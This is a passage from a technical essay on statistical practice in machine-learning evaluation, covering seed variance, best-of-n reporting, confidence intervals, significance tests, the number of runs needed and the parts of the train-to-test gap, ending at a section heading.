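Zero failures in a few runs is weak evidence. If a method fails at rate *q*, then *n* runs all succeed with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 10% gives the largest failure rate compatible with a clean record at 90% confidence, which is 54% after three runs and 37% after five, and falls below 10% only after 22. A clean record also applies only to the data it was measured on. Choi and colleagues applied the training procedure that had never failed with BERT-base to a related task, detecting made-up statements in dialogue, and 20 of 29 runs missed the minimum.

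Published models rarely come with a failure rate or results from more than one training run. Choi and colleagues randomly sampled 200 fine-tuned language models from the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face, and 198 had a model card, the page that documents a model. Of those cards, 73% included evaluation scores, three included results from more than one training run, and none included a failure rate. None of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models included a failure rate either.

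### The best of *n* runs

A paper should report the best run when a team will train several models and keep one. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, give the example of a translation system that a company trains once and uses for a long time. They prefer the mean or median when training is very expensive or must be repeated, say for each customer.

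They object to reporting a best score without the number of runs, because a larger search tends to give a higher best score. Such a score is also nearly impossible to refute, since it shows only that some run once reached it, and no number of worse replications would contradict that.

The remedy is to estimate the expected best score for a stated *n*. Dodge and four co-authors proposed this for validation scores in *Show Your Work* (2019). Sort the scores of *B* finished runs from lowest to highest, *v*₁ to *v*_B. If *n* runs are drawn at random from these, with repeats allowed, the chance that all of them are among the lowest *i* is (*i*/*B*)ⁿ. The expected best score is therefore

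$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right].$$

When *n* = 1, every score has the same weight, so the expected best score is the mean. As *n* grows, the top scores get more weight. For the three Greek-reasoning runs, the expected best is 73.8 for *n* = 1, 75.5 for *n* = 2 and 76.1 for *n* = 3.

The estimate for three runs is below the best score of 76.4 because the formula allows the same run to be drawn more than once. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this makes the estimate too low on average. They proposed drawing without repeats, which gives 73.8, 76.3 and 76.4 for one, two and three runs. They also found that bootstrap intervals for the expected best are unreliable. With 50 finished runs, the 95% intervals at *n* = 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

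Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that an unbiased estimate can still be worse than a biased one. They trained two sentiment classifiers 100 times each with random settings, then simulated having only 15 to 30 runs of each. Choosing by the unbiased estimate led to the weaker classifier more often than choosing by the original formula. Because *n* equalled the number of finished runs in this test, the unbiased estimate was the best observed score, so the experiment is also evidence against comparing two methods by their single best runs.

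Plotting the expected best score against *n* can show that the better model depends on the budget. In *Show Your Work*, logistic regression had a higher expected validation accuracy than a convolutional neural network for up to about 10 random settings, but the neural network was better with larger budgets. Reporting only the best of 50 settings would have hidden logistic regression's advantage at small budgets.

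### BERT against its successors

A large enough *n* can make an older model look better than newer ones. The table sets the best validation scores of BERT in the hundreds of runs by Dodge and colleagues beside previously published scores:

| Task | BERT, two earlier papers | BERT, best of hundreds of runs | XLNet | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 88.0 and 90.7 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
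| RTE | 70.0 and 70.4 | 77.3 | 83.8 | 86.6 | 89.2 |
| CoLA | 60.6 and 62.1 | 67.6 | 63.6 | 68.0 | 71.4 |
| SST | 92.5 and 93.2 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 96.9 |

On MRPC, the paraphrase task, changing only the random seeds in the usual recipe put BERT ahead of three models that had previously outperformed it. Its lead over RoBERTa was 0.5 points, or two or three of the 409 validation pairs. On RTE, making more attempts was enough to improve on earlier BERT results by seven points. The expected best score was still rising at the largest budget, after hundreds of runs.

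These numbers do not show that BERT is the better paraphrase detector, because the newer models had not gone through the same search. Dodge and colleagues expected the search to raise those models' scores too.

### Whether the best run is really better

A high validation score helps a user only if it predicts a high score on new data. For normally distributed scores, Bajgar and colleagues give the expected test score of the run with the best validation score as

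$$\mu_{\text{test}} + \rho\,\sigma_{\text{test}}\,c_n,$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the test scores, ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores across runs, and *c*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal values (1.16 for five runs, 1.54 for ten). They measured ρ as a rank correlation on two networks trained many times with fixed settings, one for images and one for reading comprehension, and got only 0.10 and 0.18. At 0.10, choosing the best of five seeds raises the expected test score by about 0.12 standard deviations, while the winning validation score is 1.16 standard deviations above its mean.

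The correlation rose to 0.83 when the settings of the reading network varied as well as the seed. Expected test accuracy was then 61.3% for one run and 63.3% for the best of five, but only 63.5% for the best of 20.

Failed runs should have a similar effect, because a model that only guesses will score badly on both sets. Choosing by validation score then mainly discards the failures, and a few runs are enough for that. Even if 48% of runs fail, five runs will all fail only 2.5% of the time.

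### Ten thousand seeds

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) looked for exceptional seeds in computer vision. He trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, with 10,000 seeds for 30 seconds each. He also trained it with 500 seeds for twice as long, and fine-tuned three pretrained models on the much larger ImageNet with 50 seeds each.

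| Set-up | Seeds | Mean ± standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02 ± 0.23 | 89.01 | 90.83 |
| CIFAR-10, long training | 500 | 90.70 ± 0.20 | 90.14 | 91.41 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 50 | 75.48 ± 0.10 | 75.25 | 75.69 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 pretrained without labels | 50 | 75.15 ± 0.08 | 74.98 | 75.35 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer pretrained without labels | 50 | 76.83 ± 0.11 | 76.63 | 77.09 |

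Picard concludes that lucky seeds exist, because the 1.82-point gap between the best and worst short runs would count as a publishable improvement in his field. These seeds appear to be only the extremes of a normal distribution. The best of 10,000 normally distributed scores is on average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best seed here was 3.5 above. The ImageNet gaps between best and worst runs are 4.2 to 4.6 standard deviations, and the expected gap for 50 normally distributed scores is about 4.5.

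The mean and standard deviation describe scores like these well. No runs collapsed, and the median would hardly differ from the mean. Picard's training sets are far larger than the ones where BERT runs failed, so his results are weak evidence about a dataset of 2,000 examples. He also notes that his accuracy on CIFAR-10 was typical of 2016, and that more accurate models may vary less.

The scan shows how a lucky score can arise without anyone looking for one. A researcher who makes 20 small changes to a model, none of which has any real effect, still tries 20 sets of random numbers. The best score would be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.43 points in the short CIFAR-10 set-up. Picard suspects that trial and error, followed by reviewers' preference for high scores, inflates many published results. He recommends reporting the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum.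 The minimum and maximum need to be reported with the number of runs, because the expected range of normally distributed scores grows from 1.7 standard deviations for three runs to 4.5 for 50.

### Interquartile means

The interquartile mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers there often test a method on dozens of video games and have the computing power for only three to ten runs per game.

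Agarwal and colleagues compared five methods on 26 Atari games with 100 runs each. Papers in the field usually reported the median across games of each game's average score. This median was so noisy that 50 to 100 runs per game were needed to estimate it precisely, and a method could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing it. The interquartile mean, taken over all games and runs together, had much narrower confidence intervals.

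A single fine-tuning task with three runs has far fewer scores to trim. A quarter of three runs is 0.75 of a run, and a program that rounds this down to zero discards nothing and returns the ordinary mean, 73.8 for the Greek-reasoning runs. A program that gives the lowest and highest runs a quarter of the middle run's weight returns 75.0. With five runs, rounding down discards one score at each end, which removes one failed run but leaves a second in the mean.

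With many runs, the interquartile mean can hide failures as completely as the median does. All 12 failures among the 59 RoBERTa-large runs fall in the lowest quarter, which the interquartile mean discards, so it would be about 0.97. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the interquartile mean across seeds. This is reasonable for describing typical behaviour, provided that a paper also reports the discarded scores.

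### Intervals from a handful of runs

The textbook confidence interval for a mean is based on the standard error, *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of *n* runs. For the three Greek-reasoning runs, the standard error is 2.5 points. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small for so few runs. If scores are normally distributed, the multiplier for three runs is 4.30, from Student's *t* distribution.

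The bootstrap avoids that assumption. Applied to runs instead of test examples, it repeatedly draws *n* scores with replacement and takes the middle 95% of the resulting means. The three methods give quite different intervals for the same mean of 73.8:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Standard error × 1.96 | 68.8 to 78.7 |
| Student's *t* | 62.9 to 84.7 |
| Bootstrap | 68.7 to 76.4 |

With three scores, the 95% bootstrap interval always runs from the lowest score to the highest. A resample consists of three copies of the lowest score 1 time in 27 (3.7%), and the same is true of the highest. Both probabilities exceed the 2.5% cut off at each end, so neither score is excluded. If scores are distributed symmetrically, all three fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

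Agarwal and colleagues found the same weakness at three runs per game, where their bootstrap intervals were too narrow. The intervals were good from about ten runs per game, but ten runs on 26 games give 260 scores. They resampled runs separately within each game before combining the games, and they warn that the bootstrap is less useful on a single task with few runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons but notes that it generally needs more data than Student's *t* to give tight intervals.

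Ten runs on one small dataset are still too few for a reliable interval if some runs fail. At a failure rate of 10%, ten runs contain no failure 35% of the time. Every bootstrap resample then consists of good runs, so the interval is narrow and lies above the true mean. A Student's *t* interval has the same problem because it uses the same ten scores. For three to ten runs on a single task, the individual scores and the number of failures are more informative than any interval. A paper that does give an interval should name the method used to compute it.

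## Is changing only the seed enough, and how many runs are needed?

A set of runs that differ only in their seed shows how much a score depends on luck in training. Researchers disagree about whether it can also show that one method is better than another. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that it usually can't. He treats the seed as one more setting to tune, like the learning rate, and calls three uses of it safe and two risky. To see how common each use was, he searched an archive of language-processing research in June 2021 for papers that mention both random seeds and neural networks. He classified 85 of them by their main use:

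| Use of the seed | Verdict | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Train with several seeds and keep the run with the best validation score | safe | 12 |
| Train with several seeds and let the models vote (an ensemble) | safe | 13 |
| Measure how sensitive training is to the seed | safe | 12 |
| Use one fixed seed throughout | risky | 24 |
| Compare methods using runs that vary only the seed | risky | 24 |

Of the 85 papers, 48 used one of the two risky practices, with no sign of a decline between 2015 and 2021. The search missed papers that never mention a seed, and many of those probably used only one, so fixed seeds were probably more common than in this count.

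Bethard objects to a fixed seed because it doesn't guarantee the same result elsewhere, and because an untuned seed understates what a method can achieve. He also objects to comparing runs that vary only the seed, for reasons that depend on the aim. If the aim is to compare the best model each method can produce, most seeds give models that nobody would keep. If the aim is to compare two methods in general, runs that share every other setting cover only a small part of what each method can do.

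### What a seed-only comparison can answer

Bethard quotes Reimers and Gurevych as an example of the second risky practice. They argue that nothing justifies preferring one seed to another, so a single score depends partly on chance and researchers should compare distributions of scores. In their experiment with identical methods, comparing distributions also kept false alarms near 5%.

Comparing score distributions across seeds shows which program tends to score higher with the given settings and training set. This is useful to someone who plans to run a published recipe unchanged, but it doesn't show which design idea is better. For example, Reimers and Gurevych reran two name taggers in 2017 and found that their score distributions differed significantly, with the program by Lample and colleagues ahead. The main difference between the programs is the type of network that turns a word's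 letters into numbers. But when Reimers and Gurevych compared those two types of network with all other settings equal, the two types performed about equally well.

To compare designs, they varied the other settings as well as the seed. For name tagging, they drew 232 random configurations and trained each one with two kinds of final layer, one that labels each word separately and one that takes neighbouring labels into account. The second kind scored higher in 90.5% of the configurations, with a median difference of 0.66 points. Bethard also recommends varying the other settings when comparing methods in general, so the two sides disagree less than you might think from the label "risky".

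To compare best models, Bethard recommends tuning the seed along with the other hyperparameters, then comparing the two winning models on bootstrap resamples of the test set. This supports a claim about those two models but not about the methods that produced them, because the search for the best model also involves luck. Reimers and Gurevych found that identical methods often looked different even when they compared the best of 50 runs.

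### How much variation the seed leaves out

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured other sources of variation most thoroughly, in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used five tasks: classifying small photographs, marking the objects in an image pixel by pixel, predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule, and fine-tuning BERT on SST and on RTE. For each source of randomness, they trained 200 times, changing only that source. The sources included the initial weights, the data order, dropout and the choice of training and test examples.

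They used the bootstrap to vary the examples. Each run drew a new training set with replacement from all the labelled data and took its test set from the examples left over.

Changing the examples produced the most variation. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the data order. Half the variance still corresponds to about 70% of the standard deviation, so initialisation matters, but a paper that varies only the initial weights misses the largest source of variation.

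Most of the variation from resampling seems to be sampling error in the test set. On the three classification tasks checked, the observed spread was close to what the coin-toss formula *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* predicts from the number of test examples alone. A test set that happens to be easy probably helps both methods, so comparing them on the same examples can remove part of this variation.

Hyperparameter search also adds variation. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated three common search procedures 20 times each, with up to 200 trials per search and all other randomness fixed. On average, the chosen settings caused about as much variance as the initial weights did. Tuning each method once and then running ten seeds therefore doesn't measure the variation from tuning.

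All of their BERT runs started from the same pretrained weights, so the measurements leave out the randomness of pretraining. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds. They used each model in a system that works out which person a pronoun refers to, and measured the correlation between its choices and the real share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the pretraining seed.

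### Why extra seeds soon stop helping

Suppose a researcher trains a method *k* times with new seeds but the same data split and tuned settings. If the split happens to suit the method, all *k* scores are too high, and averaging them can't remove that shared error.

Let *V* be the variance of one run's score over everything that could have varied, and let ρ be the correlation between two runs that share a split and settings. The sum of the *k* scores has *k* variance terms of size *V* and *k*(*k* − 1) covariance terms of size ρ*V*. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

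$$\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V.$$

The first term shrinks as *k* grows, but the second approaches ρ*V*. The average of *k* correlated runs is therefore only as precise as the average of *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ:

| Runs trained | Equivalent independent runs, ρ = 0.1 | Equivalent independent runs, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
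| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 2 |

Bouthillier and colleagues compared up to 100 runs of this kind with an ideal procedure that repeats the whole search for settings before every run. When only the initial weights varied, 100 runs were as precise as two ideal runs in the best case, which was RTE. When the data split varied instead, 100 runs were as precise as 2 to 10 ideal runs, depending on the task. When everything except the search for settings varied, they were as precise as 2 to 100 ideal runs.

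Varying more things between runs makes each score noisier but the average more accurate, because the runs no longer share the same chance effects. It also takes no extra compute, since either way the researcher trains 100 models with one search for settings. That took 21 hours in these experiments, compared with 1,070 hours for the ideal procedure.

The limit applies to estimates of how well a method would do on other samples of data. On one fixed split, more seeds keep improving the estimate. Reimers and Gurevych show this by comparing identical methods on the same training and test sets. On their noisiest task, marking events in news text, 95% of the differences between single runs were below 4.32 F1 points. This threshold fell to 1.93 for averages of five runs and 0.97 for averages of 20, almost exactly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of runs averaged. But a difference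 measured very precisely with many seeds on one split may disappear on another.

### How often the better method should win

Bouthillier and colleagues suggest judging a comparison by the probability that method A beats method B in a single pair of runs. One can estimate it by training both methods on the same series of random splits and counting how often A scores higher. They propose 75% as the threshold for a meaningful improvement, because it separated noise from published improvements well on all five tasks. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a 75% probability that A beats B corresponds to a difference in mean scores of about 0.95 standard deviations.

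The full rule uses a bootstrap confidence interval for the share of pairs that A wins. The lower end must be above 50%, so that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the upper end must be above 75%, so that a meaningful improvement is possible. A can therefore pass while winning fewer than 75% of the observed pairs. With 29 pairs, 20 wins (69%) are enough.

They tested three rules on scores simulated with the spreads measured in their experiments. A false alarm means declaring an improvement when A is no better. A miss means failing to declare one when A would really win at least 75% of the time.

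| Rule | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Compare averages of 50 runs against a fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Share of 50 paired runs that A wins | about 5% | about 30% |

Comparing averages does badly here because the threshold is too high. Bouthillier and colleagues set it at two standard deviations of a single run, to match the typical size of published improvements. With 50 runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is only 0.2 standard deviations, so a difference must exceed ten standard errors to count. A *t* test also compares averages, but it calculates the threshold from the spread and the number of runs.

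They calculate that 29 runs per method are enough to detect a true 75% winning rate with a 5% chance of missing it. The 30% in the table is higher partly because it allows for runs that share one search for settings. By the same calculation, detecting a winning rate of 60% takes about 180 runs, and 55% takes more than 700.

### How many runs a given difference needs

Most researchers think in accuracy points rather than winning rates. The standard formula for the number of runs uses the seed-to-seed standard deviation *s* and the smallest true difference *d* worth detecting.

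With *n* runs per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*). A two-sided test at the 5% level calls the difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed difference varies around *d*, and in 90% of experiments it is larger than *d* minus 1.28 standard errors. To detect the difference 90% of the time, *d* must therefore be at least 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

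$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,s}{d}\right)^2.$$

Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied this formula to their Greek-reasoning model, where *s* was 4.4 points. Detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, takes 11 runs per method, and detecting a 3.2-point effect takes 40. They couldn't afford either. Halving the difference always quadruples the number of runs, and so does doubling the spread:

| Set-up | *s* | 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
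|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-prompt detection, LoRA with a tuned learning rate | 0.65 | 9 | under 5 | under 5 |
| BERT on RTE, 20 epochs with bias correction | 2.7 | 154 | 39 | 7 |
| Greek reasoning | 4.4 | 407 | 102 | 17 |
| BERT on RTE, three epochs without correction | 6.9 | 1,000 | 250 | 40 |

The two RTE rows show that a more stable recipe can help as much as more computation. The longer recipe takes about 6.7 times as many steps per run but needs about 6.5 times fewer runs, so the total computation is nearly the same, and the models are better.

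The formula treats *s* as known. Allowing for uncertainty about *s* adds roughly one run per method when samples are small. Poor estimates of *s* from pilot experiments are a larger problem. The 95% interval for the Greek-reasoning spread is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the formula gives anything from 3 to 406 runs for the same 6.3-point difference. With three runs, the interval extends from 0.52 to 6.3 times the measured spread, compared with 0.69 to 1.83 times with ten runs. These intervals also assume normally distributed scores, which is doubtful when some runs fail. A published spread from many runs of a similar set-up may be a better guide than a pilot of three.

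Using too few runs can also exaggerate the differences that do reach significance. With three runs per method and a spread of 4.4, a difference has to reach about 10 points to be significant at the 5% level. If the true difference is 6.3 points, every significant result in that direction will overstate it by more than half.

### Three kinds of test

Welch's *t* test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error and allows the two methods to have different spreads:

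$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B}}.$$

In the Nepali experiment by Pant and colleagues, for example, Gemma-2-2B averaged 29.02 over three seeds (standard deviation 0.62) and Llama-3.2-3B averaged 30.51 (standard deviation 0.76) on chrF++, a 100-point score for overlap with the reference answers. The standard error of the difference is 0.57 points, so *t* is about 2.6. That would be significant with many runs, but it falls short of the critical value of about 2.8 for three runs per model. The 95% interval for Llama's lead runs from −0.1 to 3.1 points.

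Unlike Welch's test, a permutation test doesn't assume that the scores are roughly normally distributed. It pools the scores, reassigns them to the two methods in every possible way, and counts how often the reassigned difference is at least as large as the real one. If the methods are identical, the labels are arbitrary, so the real difference is unlikely to be among the largest. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a permutation test on the one recipe effect that survived their seed experiment, a difference of 6.9 points, and got a *p*-value of 0.0008.

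Permutation tests can't reach significance with very few runs. With three runs per method, the six scores can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. The most extreme split and its mirror image always give the largest difference, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per method, it is 0.03. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of training a text-generating model with three seeds each. The worst run of one beat the best run of the other on every measure, in one case by 4.4 points, and changing the seed barely moved the scores. A permutation test still gives 0.10, but Welch's test, which takes the size of the gap into account, would find the difference highly significant. Three runs can be enough when the gap is large compared with the spread.

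A bootstrap test resamples each method's runs thousands of times and measures how often the difference between the methods changes sign. If each method has three runs and the two groups don't overlap, no resample can reverse the order, so the test gives a *p*-value of zero. A permutation test on the same data gives 0.10. With three runs, the bootstrap test is therefore as overconfident as the bootstrap interval.

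### What pairing can remove

Two methods are paired when run *i* of each uses the same data split, and the same random choices where possible. The test then uses the difference within each pair. If both methods have standard deviation *s* and their scores have correlation *r* across pairs, the variance of a difference is

$$2s^2(1-r),$$

and the number of pairs needed falls by a factor of 1 − *r*. With a correlation of 0.5, half as many runs are enough.

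Pairing removes only the luck that affects both methods in the same way, such as an easy test set or an unrepresentative training set. Models with different architectures don't share initial weights, so using the same seed doesn't pair their initializations. Even a shared data order may help little. In the BERT experiments by Dodge and colleagues, no single source of randomness accounted for most of the spread on RTE, which suggests that a data order that is bad for one method may not be bad for another.

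Pairing can hurt a little when there are very few runs, although Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing when in doubt because it can't hurt. Three pairs give only three differences, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30, compared with 2.78 for an unpaired test on the same six runs with equal spreads. If the pairs are uncorrelated, the paired interval is about 55% wider on average.

Pairing works best when the two methods start from the same model. Sellam and colleagues took each of their 25 pretrained BERT models and continued pretraining it on text with the gendered pronouns swapped. The correlation with real employment shares ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before and from 0.0 to 0.4 after, so the two groups overlapped. But within pairs, the correlation fell for most seeds, and the average fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (*p* = 0.001).

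The paired version of the permutation test flips the sign of each difference instead of reassigning scores. With *n* pairs there are 2ⁿ combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/2ⁿ, or about 0.06 for five pairs and 0.03 for six. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, has the same limit. This is why Reimers and Gurevych recommend at least six runs per method for significance at the 5% level and eight at the 1% level. Six runs make a significant result possible, but they don't guarantee that the test will detect a real difference.

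*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses a sign-flipping test to compare training with real and random rewards. It notes that the test requires the paired differences to be symmetric around zero under the hypothesis of no difference, and that equal averages alone are not enough. It also averages the checkpoints of each run before testing, because several checkpoints from one run aren't independent runs.

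### Test items and seeds answer different questions

A confidence interval can describe uncertainty from the choice of test items or from the training runs. Pant and colleagues calculated both for the same comparisons, using 1,000 test items and three seeds per model. They calculated the first by resampling the test items with the trained models fixed, and the second by applying Welch's formula to each model's three scores with the test items fixed.

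| Comparison (first model minus second) | Difference in chrF++ | 95% interval over test items | 95% interval over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B | −1.59 | −2.01 to −1.14 | −3.58 to 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B | −1.50 | −1.92 to −1.06 | −3.09 to 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B | +0.68 | 0.26 to 1.10 | −0.98 to 2.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B | −0.09 | −0.50 to 0.31 | −2.12 to 1.93 |

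The interval over test items shows whether these trained models would keep their order on new questions of the same kind, and in the first three rows they would. The interval over seeds shows whether newly trained models would keep the same order on the same 1,000 questions. For chrF++, three seeds are too few to tell in any row. A team choosing among the existing models can rely on the first interval, but a team that plans to train its own needs the second.

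For Gemma and Llama-3.2-3B, the standard error is about 0.22 points from the test items and 0.57 from the seeds. Adding thousands of test questions would hardly reduce the total uncertainty, so the comparison needs more seeds. The sample-size formula gives five runs per model to detect a 1.5-point difference with this much variation between seeds, or six with the allowance for small samples.

Variation between seeds is sometimes too small to obscure the differences between models. For loss per byte of text, the runs of each model barely differed, and both kinds of interval excluded zero for every pair of models.

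Neither interval covers both sources of uncertainty, as Pant and colleagues point out. The Multi-Bootstrap, designed by Sellam and colleagues, does. Each round resamples the seeds and test items with replacement, then recomputes the difference between the methods' average scores. In a paired design, both methods get the same drawn seeds and items. In an unpaired design, they share only the items. If each pretrained model has several fine-tuning runs, the Multi-Bootstrap averages those runs before resampling.

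The MultiBERTs paper used bootstrap resampling to compare two ways of reducing the correlation between a model's gender bias and occupational gender statistics: pretraining on pronoun-swapped text from the beginning, or adding such text at the end. Using it from the beginning reduced the correlation by about 0.06 more. The *p*-value for this difference was 0.005 when resampling only the 25 seeds, 0.053 when resampling only the 60 occupations in the test set, and 0.132 when resampling both. Considering only the seeds would have suggested a clear improvement, though it might not hold for other occupations.

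Current papers often report variation over test examples or variation between runs, but not both. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), a benchmark for Bashkir, trained its adapters with a single seed and calculated intervals over test examples. The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that these intervals don't measure variation between runs, and it calls for at least three seeds to separate close results such as 0.736 and 0.709. By the sample-size formula, three runs would be enough for that 2.7-point difference only if the spread were about one point or less. At the Greek-reasoning spread, 56 runs would be needed.

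Intervals over seeds can also leave out some sources of variation. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tests whether a model picks up a trait from data that another model generated. It reports *t* intervals over five fine-tuning seeds, but all five runs for a given trait train on the same generated dataset, so the intervals include variation from training but not from generating the data.

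### Many comparisons at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one of every 20 comparisons between equal methods, on average. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and detects at least as many real differences. It sorts the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. For *p*-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. The second *p*-value is above its threshold, so only the first result counts as significant, although all three are below 0.05.

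Correcting for multiple tests increases the number of runs needed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies Holm's method separately to seven groups of related tests, with 290 tests in all and 150 in the largest group. In that group, the smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.00033 for any result to be significant. A sign-flipping test can't produce a value that small with fewer than 13 pairs of runs, however large the difference is.

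The replication of trait transmission does not correct for multiple tests, because its claim is about a pattern across many traits and models. This is reasonable as long as readers look at how many intervals exclude zero and don't treat any single interval as a finding.

Testing on several datasets raises a similar problem. Researchers can apply the Wilcoxon test to the differences, with each dataset as one observation, but Bouthillier and colleagues note that papers typically use only three to five datasets. Even with five, the test can't reach the 5% level. They describe an alternative, which is to accept a method only if it improves on every dataset, with a correction for the number of tests. This criterion becomes harder to meet as datasets are added. In competitions with hundreds of entries, they consider the choice of winner partly arbitrary, since a different test set might have changed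 the order at the top.

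## What does a gap between training and test scores show?

The train-to-test gap is a model's score on its training set minus its score on held-out test examples. The training score is usually higher. The gap combines several differences with different causes, and a large gap can be harmless, though researchers often treat one as a sign of overfitting. A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't help with new ones.

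### Splitting the gap

Suppose a model has scores on its training set, its validation set, an in-distribution test set and an out-of-distribution test set. The total gap, from the training set to the out-of-distribution set, is then

$$\underbrace{(\text{training}-\text{validation})}_{\text{fitting gap}}+\underbrace{(\text{validation}-\text{in-distribution test})}_{\text{selection gap}}+\underbrace{(\text{in-distribution}-\text{out-of-distribution test})}_{\text{shift gap}}.$$

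The fitting gap is how much better the model does on examples it trained on than on other examples from the same source. The selection gap combines the upward bias from choosing a model by its validation score with the sampling error of two finite sets. The shift gap appears when test examples come from another source or are harder.

The following accuracies are invented. Two models learned to tell positive from negative film reviews, and the out-of-distribution test consists of complaints to a phone company:

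| | Training | Validation | Test, film reviews | Test, complaints | Fitting gap | Selection gap | Shift gap | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 82 | 80 | 74 | 18 | 2 | 6 | 26 |
| Model B | 86 | 82 | 80 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 26 |

Both models have a total gap of 26 points and the same accuracy on film reviews. Model A has memorised its training set but is still fairly accurate on complaints. Model B has a small fitting gap, but it probably relies on something specific to film reviews. A researcher who chose the model with the smaller fitting gap would pick B, which is 14 points worse on complaints.

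The selection gap of 2 points could easily be due to chance. If the validation and test sets have 277 examples each, the difference between two accuracies near 80% has a standard error of 3.4 points. This sampling noise is also why the selection gap is often negative on small datasets.

*Applicability of memorization indicators for early spotting of overfitting while recalibrating sEMG-decoders* (2026) describes a network trained on electrical signals from the muscles of 20 people to sort the signals into 49 classes. Accuracy was 52% on the training data and 34% on test data, but averaged only 6.5% for ten new people, where guessing would give about 2%. The total gap of 45.5 points consists of 18 points between the training and test data and 27.5 points from the change of people. More training data from the same 20 people might narrow the first gap but would probably do little about the second.

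Papers use "generalization gap" for different parts of this sum. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the loss of performance on new examples from the training distribution, which is the fitting gap. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) uses it for accuracy at the training difficulties minus accuracy on harder problems, which is a shift gap.

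### Why a perfect training score can be harmless

The fitting gap can grow because the training score rises while the validation score stays the same. The model then does no worse on new examples than it did before.

Mosbach and colleagues trained 450 BERT models on RTE and found that validation accuracy did not fall even when the final training loss was as low as 0.00001. At that loss the model must answer every training example correctly, because one wrong answer among 2,491 would raise the average loss to at least 0.00028. If such a model has 67.3% validation accuracy, the average for their recommended recipe, its fitting gap is about 33 points. Stopping earlier would have made the gap smaller without making the model more accurate.

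Models with almost the same training loss still differed noticeably in validation accuracy. Once every run fits the training set, training scores can't be used to tell which run is better. The experiment measured only accuracy, and only on in-distribution examples, so it can't rule out that long training harms the model's confidence estimates or its accuracy on other kinds of data.

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, found the same pattern on another task. When they fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on correctly labelled news text to mark names, its validation score held steady however long they trained.

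### When fitting the training set does harm

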